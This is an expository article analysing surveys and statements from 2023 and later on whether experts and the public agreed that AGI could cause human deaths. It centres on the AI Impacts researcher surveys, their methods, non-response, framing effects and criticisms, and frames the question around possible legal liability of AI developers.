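# Expert and public agreement, by 2023, that AI development could lead to AGI capable of causing human death

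## The question and its four parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. By the end of 2023, several companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, aimed to build one. Some prominent researchers, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had publicly warned that such a system might kill people, possibly everyone. Others thought the warnings were baseless. Surveys, forecasts, opinion polls, signed statements and official documents provide evidence of how far experts and the public agreed about the danger at that time.

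The answer has a legal use. Suppose that a for-profit company in the United States is developing AGI that may cause human extinction, and that its staff know this, intend no harm and tell nobody outside. Whether this is already a crime depends partly on how dangerous an activity must look before the law treats it as a danger to life, and on how much agreement that requires among experts and people in general. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a 2026 blog post by a writer who is not a lawyer, answers "yes and no" to whether it is a crime. American law punishes reckless endangerment, but according to the post it seldom acts on speculation about what might kill, and mostly stops people from repeating roughly what has killed before. AGI had no record of killing people in 2023, so a court would have had to rely on what informed people expected.

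When they expected it also matters legally, because courts judge conduct by what a person knew, or should have known, at the time. A court would not fault an engineer who trained a model in December 2023 for being unaware of a discovery made in 2025. A harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected a harm of that general kind.

### What counts as AGI

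Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in industrial or military operations. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this passage in a long list of competing definitions. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

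OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition at least suggests a test, though it doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most".

Survey researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. The best-known figures of 2023 come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather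 than adoption. "Every task" includes surgery and house wiring, so this definition is harder to meet than OpenAI's. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used HLMI to mean machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier. A respondent could consistently expect AGI by OpenAI's definition within ten years and HLMI by AI Impacts' definition in sixty.

Better evidence does not always settle such differences. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4, its critics largely accepted the account of what the model could do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether those abilities amounted to general intelligence. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, also from 2023, grades systems by how capable and how general they are instead of setting a single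 threshold.

The exact threshold for AGI may matter less than it seems for a question about deaths. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It points out that dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology or cyberattack, may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined.

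### Four claims in one sentence

"AI development could lead to AGI capable of causing human death" sounds like one claim. It contains four:

1. AGI can be built.
2. Current methods, or extensions of them, could get there.
3. Such a system could kill people.
4. The chance of that is more than negligible.

Many people accept some of these and reject others. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a few commentators who deny that anyone will ever reach AGI, as well as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to fear death from it, but might still worry about less capable systems.

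More common sceptics accept that AGI is possible but doubt that today's neural networks will get there without a new discovery. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Only about a quarter agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, yet about three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so roughly half the sample or more held the second view without endorsing the first. The sample is small and later than 2023, but it is enough to show that experts can accept one claim without the other.

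The claim about current methods matters in court because it connects the danger to the defendant. If AGI needs an unknown breakthrough, a company that was enlarging its language models in 2023 was not obviously getting closer to building it, however deadly AGI would be.

The claim that such a system could kill people requires the least of the four, since almost any powerful machine can. People who dispute it tend to say that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, or that its operators can always switch it off. Both replies address the fear of a machine that acts on its own, but they do little to rule out a person using the system to kill.

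The last part is the size of the chance, on which opinions differ most. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gives a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the chance is effectively zero. A person can accept that AGI is coming and could kill people, and still put the chance at one in a million. Whether a chance is negligible also depends on the stakes, since a one-in-a-thousand chance is small for a flat tyre but alarming for a bridge collapse.

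In one question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then say how good or bad the result would be. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10%, even though they put the overall chance of disaster from HLMI at 5%.

### How many deaths, and by what route

An AI system might kill one person, many people, or everyone. A court may need only one death, but most expert surveys asked about the most severe outcomes. The usual wording, which Grace and colleagues used, is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Michael and colleagues (2022) asked computational linguists about a slightly less final outcome, a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

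The surveys are still useful despite the mismatch. Extinction involves deaths, so the chance that AI kills at least one person cannot be lower than the chance that it kills everyone. An estimate for extinction is therefore a lower bound on the probability a court would care about. The bound is not strict, because the estimates also cover "disempowerment", which people could survive. It may also be far below the true figure, since a researcher who put extinction at zero might have thought thousands of deaths quite likely, and readers cannot tell from the answer.

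The route to a death matters as much as the number of dead:

- In misuse, a person sets out to kill and the system helps, for example by assisting with an engineered virus.
- In an accident, the system does its job badly. A medical program recommends a fatal dose.
- In loss of human control, a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it.

Any of these could in principle kill one person or many. The list is not quite complete, since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds the danger that powerful AI leads to war by upsetting the balance between states.

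Misuse and accident do not require AGI. According to a commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, GPT-4 can already give non-technical users some help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The commentary supports laws against such misuse but argues that they are insufficient because the leading companies are racing towards AGI and their systems will grow more dangerous as they approach it.

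So two experts can agree that "AI could kill people" while one is thinking of a terrorist using AI and the other of an AI system that nobody can switch off. They may disagree entirely about what the company ought to have done, since tighter control over customers addresses the first danger but does little about the second.

### What people mean by consensus

A consensus is agreement by a large majority on a stated claim, but people often speak of a consensus on AI risk without stating the claim. The claim could be that lethal AGI is possible, that the possibility deserves precautions, or that its probability is about 5%, or 50%. Evidence of agreement on one of these claims is not necessarily evidence of agreement on the others.

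Researchers disagreed widely in 2023 about how likely this outcome was. The first version of the AI Impacts paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), opens by noting "a lack of apparent consensus among AI experts on the future of AI". The same survey found broad agreement that society should give more priority to research on AI safety. These results are compatible. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners argue about how likely a given war is and prepare for it anyway. Similarly, hundreds of people signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

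However, people can support precautions without believing in the danger. Research is a modest precaution, and people can favour it for many reasons. The AI Impacts survey defined safety research as any work aimed primarily at minimising the potential risks of AI, and half of the 2023 respondents to that question were shown examples that included bias in AI systems. A researcher who worried about unfair hiring software but not about human deaths could have asked for more safety research.

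Any claim of agreement must also specify who agreed. Agreement among people who publish on machine learning shows what a company's own scientists could have been expected to know, while public agreement is better evidence of what an ordinary person would have feared. The two groups' views may differ.

### Five people and a percentage

Readers mostly see survey results as a single number. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 34%.

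The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, 10%. If the most worried researcher raises their answer to 84%, the mean doubles to 20% but the median stays at 5%. A mean well above the median is therefore usually caused by a few very high answers.

Neither number is a consensus. Only one of the five said 5%, while two said less and two said more, so "Experts believe there is a 5% chance" would misdescribe four of them. Counting how many gave at least a given figure is a more useful measure of agreement. Three of the five, a narrow majority, put the chance at 5% or higher, and two put it at 10% or higher.

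The same five people are now asked again, after being reminded of the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. They answer 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median has fallen from 5% to 0.1%, although nothing about AI has changed. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented rather than by what it asks.

Real framing effects can be larger than the one in the invented example. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower after examples of low-probability events. Experts' answers also depend on framing. In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every task was almost seventy years earlier than the date for machines that can do every occupation, although the two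 events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues do not know why, and the questions did differ in other ways. They gave different versions of many questions to random subsets of respondents, which shows how much the wording matters but not which wording brings out what people really think.

### Why the end of 2023

There is an unusual amount of dated evidence of what people believed about AI in this period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI appeared that spring, and by the autumn governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union were working on regulation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers between 5 and 24 October.

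The warnings also became hard to miss in 2023. In 2021, an AI developer could somewhat plausibly have dismissed talk of lethal AGI as a niche interest among specialists, but by December 2023 that excuse would have sounded odd. The biggest change was in how many people other than researchers had heard about the risk. The median chance researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

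Later work needs care for the same reason. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition and scores GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. No developer could have consulted these scores in 2023. Later surveys can still help show whether the answers people gave that autumn were a passing reaction to ChatGPT or a more settled view.

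## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading each survey. The 2023 survey is the source of the claim, widely reported in January 2024, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Its answers can be compared with earlier ones because almost all of the questions were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

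### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts built its mailing lists from researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, where most of the field's research appears. In 2016 and 2022, it contacted researchers from two of them, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, or 21%. The 2022 survey drew 738 replies, a 17% response rate. That year AI Impacts invited only a random half of the researchers because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses.

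In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at one of the six venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459. This method doesn't require anyone to judge who is an expert, but it gives a student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory.

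The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no more reason than others to take part. On 11 October, AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering one small group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another small group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It sent the main invitations on 15 October, followed by four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. The other 2,778 made up 15% of those with working addresses, and 95% of them reached the end.

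To cover many topics in a short survey, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so each got far fewer than 2,778 answers. Little of this shortfall comes from people skipping questions they disliked. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, Grace reports that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because the selection was random, each smaller group should resemble the full set of respondents, apart from chance differences.

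Every respondent received a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one of three questions about extinction. Of all respondents, 97% answered the general question and 95% answered the extinction question they received.

AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students before using them, and published its analysis plan in advance. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a peer-reviewed version of the results in October 2025.

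### What researchers answered in 2023

For the general question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%.

The survey ended with the extinction questions, which did not require respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. In one, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing" human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another specified a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last repeated the wording about AI advances and added "within the next 100 years".

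| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

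Grace and colleagues report that a majority gave at least 5% on every one of the four questions. That is the most that the survey supports by way of agreement on a number. At 10% the majority is gone, except for a bare 51% on the question about losing control. (Grace and colleagues once describe the shares in the last column as people who gave *more* than 10%, but then the median on that question could not be exactly 10%.)

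The median for losing control of AI was twice the median for AI advances, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and the gap is smaller than the medians make it look. On the question about AI advances, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% and the middle respondent gave 5%, so fewer than 3% can have chosen anything in between. Because people answered in round numbers, bunching at 5% and 10%, a shift of a few respondents from one to the other is enough to double the median.

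The general question also produced a lower mean than the extinction questions, although it assumes HLMI and so should, if anything, have produced a higher one. The format may explain this. Respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to take every point for "extremely bad" from another outcome, while those filling in a single box can write any number without considering the alternatives. Neither format is clearly better, so 9% and 16.2% are best treated as two measurements of the same opinion.

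In the general question, 68% of respondents gave good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones. Nearly half of this group (48%), or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so at least that many did not rule out an outcome as bad as extinction, though the probability they gave it could be very small.

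AI Impacts also asked 671 of the respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a total of 55%. Only 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". A developer accused of ignoring a known danger could fairly cite this result as evidence that most specialists thought much of the alarm was ill-informed.

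This does not contradict the other answers, however. If the 671 were typical, 55% of respondents blamed misunderstanding and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so at least 13% did both. A researcher may consistently think that most public fear comes from films about robots and still worry about a different danger. The question also did not specify whose concerns it meant or about which risks, so an answer could refer to fears of unemployment or of extinction.

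Respondents agreed more about what to do, with 70% wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority. They also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", meaning that a system may follow its instructions literally and produce results nobody intended. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at present.

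When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of respondents chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the release of ChatGPT cannot explain that estimate. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and barely changed in 2023.

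Researchers became slightly less worried on the general question between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, even though ChatGPT made AI a subject of daily news in that period. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These figures fell even though their forecasts for the arrival of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier.

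The 2022 figures are less reliable than the 2023 ones. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, and 559 of the 738 answered the general question. If the least worried people tended to give up early, the 2022 mean was too high and the real fall was smaller than it appears. Only 149 people answered the 2022 extinction question about AI advances, and 162 answered the one about inability to control AI, but the medians, 5% and 10%, were the same a year later. Adding four venues in 2023 probably made little difference, because Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the whole sample.

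### The people who did not answer

The survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,704 of them answered the general question. Of those, 58%, or about 1,570, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 15,755 did not answer this question, and their answers could have changed that percentage substantially.

If all of those 15,755 would have given less than 5%, then only 1,570 of the 18,459 invited researchers held the view, or about 8.5%. If all of them would have given 5% or more, then 17,325 held it, or about 94%. Someone who knew nothing about the missing researchers could say only that the true share was between 8.5% and 94%.

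Neither extreme is believable, because each would require thousands of people to agree perfectly. The overall majority would disappear if fewer than about 49% of the missing researchers held the view, compared with 58% of those who answered. Surveys with low response rates can easily have a gap that small. The overall share would drop below a quarter only if fewer than about 19% of the missing researchers held it, a third of the rate among respondents. A modest bias could therefore overturn the claim that most AI researchers gave at least 5%, but only a much larger one could overturn the claim that a large minority did.

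AI Impacts checked how much people who left the survey early could have affected its results. 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. People who began answering and then gave up would have had a smaller effect. AI Impacts calculates that if the least worried 5% had dropped out before the end, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.

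A better check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who work on AI safety might be especially keen to take part, and they would presumably choose the top answer, "a great deal", but only 10.3% of respondents did. AI Impacts found that the median on the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that at most it had come up in conversation a few times. Respondents with a strong interest in the subject therefore did not produce the headline figure, though they may have raised the mean somewhat, since those who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers.

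This check can't detect the opposite problem, that some researchers didn't take part because they found such surveys silly or harmful. AI Impacts has little evidence about them. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve of the tens of thousands did, and two of the twelve said one of their reasons was to avoid the effects of such research, such as encouraging calls to slow AI down.

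AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women answered at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the invited researchers, so correcting for their lower response rate would change little. For example, if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give at least 5%, the correction would lower the overall share giving that answer by less than one point. People with a first degree from Asia answered at 84% of the average rate but gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the result.

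The audience at a public event at Harvard University gives a rough idea of how a heavily self-selected group answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the one on AI advances. The mean before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. The comparison is loose, because the audience answered more than two years later, to slightly different wording, by choosing a range. Still, the AI Impacts respondents' answers don't resemble those of people who came to an event because the subject worried them.

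These checks make the low end of the 8.5% to 94% range very unlikely, but they don't establish a narrower range, because nobody has measured the opinions of the people who didn't respond. AI Impacts says it could do more, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 to answer and seeing whether the results change. Until someone does that, the share of all invited researchers who would have given at least 5% might reasonably be somewhat under or over half.

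### Objections to the survey

When the results made headlines, several researchers complained that the questions were loaded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to being told to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

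AI Impacts replies that half of respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. It also worded the question in several ways to see whether the answers changed. Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the general question, and anyone who quotes its result should repeat the assumption. But the extinction questions did not contain the assumption, and their figures were higher. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because respondents who are asked about extinction twice can infer that the organisers take it seriously, however the questions are worded.

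Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. Only the question about inability to control AI mentions a mechanism, and it does so in a few words. If a respondent answered 10% to the question about AI advances, readers therefore cannot tell whether that person feared misuse, war or loss of control.

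AI Impacts acknowledges that its questions also covered disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction. This is the most serious problem with using the survey as evidence about deaths. Grace suspects that the fraction is low, because some respondents commented on other kinds of catastrophe and AI researchers seem in conversation to worry more about other things. The popular summary, a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, therefore goes beyond what the respondents said.

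The organisers' ties to effective altruism also drew criticism. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of the movement, which tries to use resources to do the most good and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied its work on AI, told Scientific American that some people in the field resent the movement's influence over the agenda.

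AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please funders, and that much of what it raised went to the respondents. It also argues that spending about $100,000 on reducing bias would make little sense if it wanted to introduce bias. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, although AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment. These replies address the suspicion that someone rigged the answers better than they address concerns about the choice of subject, which an organisation's interests can affect without any dishonesty.

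Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned AI Impacts' choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might have given more weight to discrimination and other present harms. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had done herself, and that junior people answer in their place. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome, which is some evidence that such a skew would not have changed those estimates much. The choice of venues does limit whom the respondents represent. This matters less when assessing what a company's own technical staff could have known, since they are more likely to publish at NeurIPS than at an ethics conference.

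AI Impacts has responded to criticism of its low response rate by saying that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis by Hamilton (2003) found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but only about 10% would be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This shows that the organisers did a competent job, but not that the people who answered are typical, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample. The evidence on whether they are typical comes from the checks on non-response.

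Another objection is that AI researchers are not forecasters. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not require them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues largely agree, noting that specialists often forecast badly in their own fields and that the answers varied so much that many must be far from the truth. AI Impacts defends the survey because it refutes the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. It also argues that policy has to rest on guesses about the future anyway, so it may as well use those of informed people.

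The objection is strong against treating 5% as a measurement of the danger, but much weaker against using the survey as a record of opinion. If the legal question is what an informed person in 2023 would have expected, the respondents' beliefs are themselves the evidence, even if they turn out to be wrong. A defendant would certainly still question how much weight a belief deserves when its holder has no method for arriving at it.

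A last doubt is that someone who regards extinction as wildly improbable may still write 5%, because it feels like a small number. Members of the public have given far lower estimates when the question reminded them of other rare events. AI Impacts thinks its own respondents are unlikely to have made this mistake. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and the mistake could not explain the many answers well above 10%. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest, whereas more thought should have lowered the estimates if they were too high by mistake. The argument is reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tested it by giving its respondents the same reminders.

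### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The answers test whether the opinions of 2023 lasted, though they come too late to show what anyone knew that year. The figures below come from press accounts. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

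The median answer to the question about AI advances rose to 10% from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three extinction questions, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%, with 51% giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives matching figures for the number of respondents, the mean and the median.

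Opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. In 2023, about 47% of the people who answered any of the three extinction questions had given at least 10%, so that share rose by about four percentage points. This was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because so few people choose a number in between. The mean on the question about AI advances rose by only about two points. The lower response rate, 10% instead of 15%, could also account for some of the change.

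Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, much the same as in 2023, but that they were evenly divided on the pace of AI progress, with 34% preferring faster and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Asked about possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals or a resulting catastrophe, the figures were 46% and 43%. About half of these researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extinction-level outcome, yet fewer than half considered the best-known route to it a substantial concern for the coming decades. Some may expect the danger later or by another route.

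The 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. These researchers have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its lists, so fewer of them would have been invited. Their knowledge is also what a court would most want to establish.

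## Other surveys of researchers, and whether current methods would reach AGI

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

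Three later surveys are a better check on the AI Impacts figures because other teams chose the respondents. All three were complete before ChatGPT came out.

### Risk estimates from other teams

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at the University of Oxford, sent a survey to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. Respondents assumed that HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's easier sense, would exist at some point. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

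| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

The mean across all respondents was 18%, twice the 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023. But 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees think the field should return to building general AI. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are the fairer comparison with people who publish at mainstream conferences. Together they averaged about 7%, though there were only 55 of them.

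Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so about two thirds of the respondents knew who was asking. The invitation said Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom also urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That may have encouraged some sceptics to reply, but the mention of the book may have put others off.

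*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that reused AI Impacts' question about long-run outcomes. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In September 2019, the team invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. In all, 373 people answered the question about outcomes.

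In the 2019 survey, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome was 7%, close to the 2023 figure. The median was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. A majority of respondents gave at least 5% in 2023 but not in 2019. Eleven per cent of the 2019 respondents were certain that the outcome would be good, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be overconfidence.

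A milder definition could explain part of the difference. Newly invited researchers read that HLMI meant machines able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines may sound less dangerous than ones that do everything better than anyone. But people who had answered in 2016 saw the original definition again, and their overall outlook did not differ significantly from the newcomers'. This returning group was small, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

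For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They advertised on Twitter, through mailing lists and at a conference, and promised $10 to charity for each response. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

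Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, weakly or fully. One statement was that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe no less severe than an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and respondents who said they belonged to an under-represented minority (53%).

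This wording is closer to a question about deaths than AI Impacts' wording, because people could survive "disempowerment" but an all-out nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of them. But some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so Michael and colleagues think 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. The phrase "decisions made by AI" also doesn't obviously cover a person who uses AI to kill, and some respondents objected that AI systems do not make decisions.

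However, nearly two thirds of those who took a side rejected the statement, even though it only called a catastrophe plausible. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers that summer and found a median probability estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The two groups may have disagreed, but the question format probably also affected the results. Someone who would estimate the probability at 2% might well choose "disagree" when asked whether a catastrophe is plausible.

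Together, these surveys suggest that a substantial minority of researchers took the danger seriously before ChatGPT, but they don't show a stable majority for any particular estimate of the risk.

### When researchers expected HLMI

A danger from AGI matters less to a developer in 2023 if nobody expects AGI for a century. Researchers' estimates of when AGI would arrive varied with the definition, the year they were asked and how the question was framed.

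| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
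| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, while those in 2022 gave the same chance by 2029.

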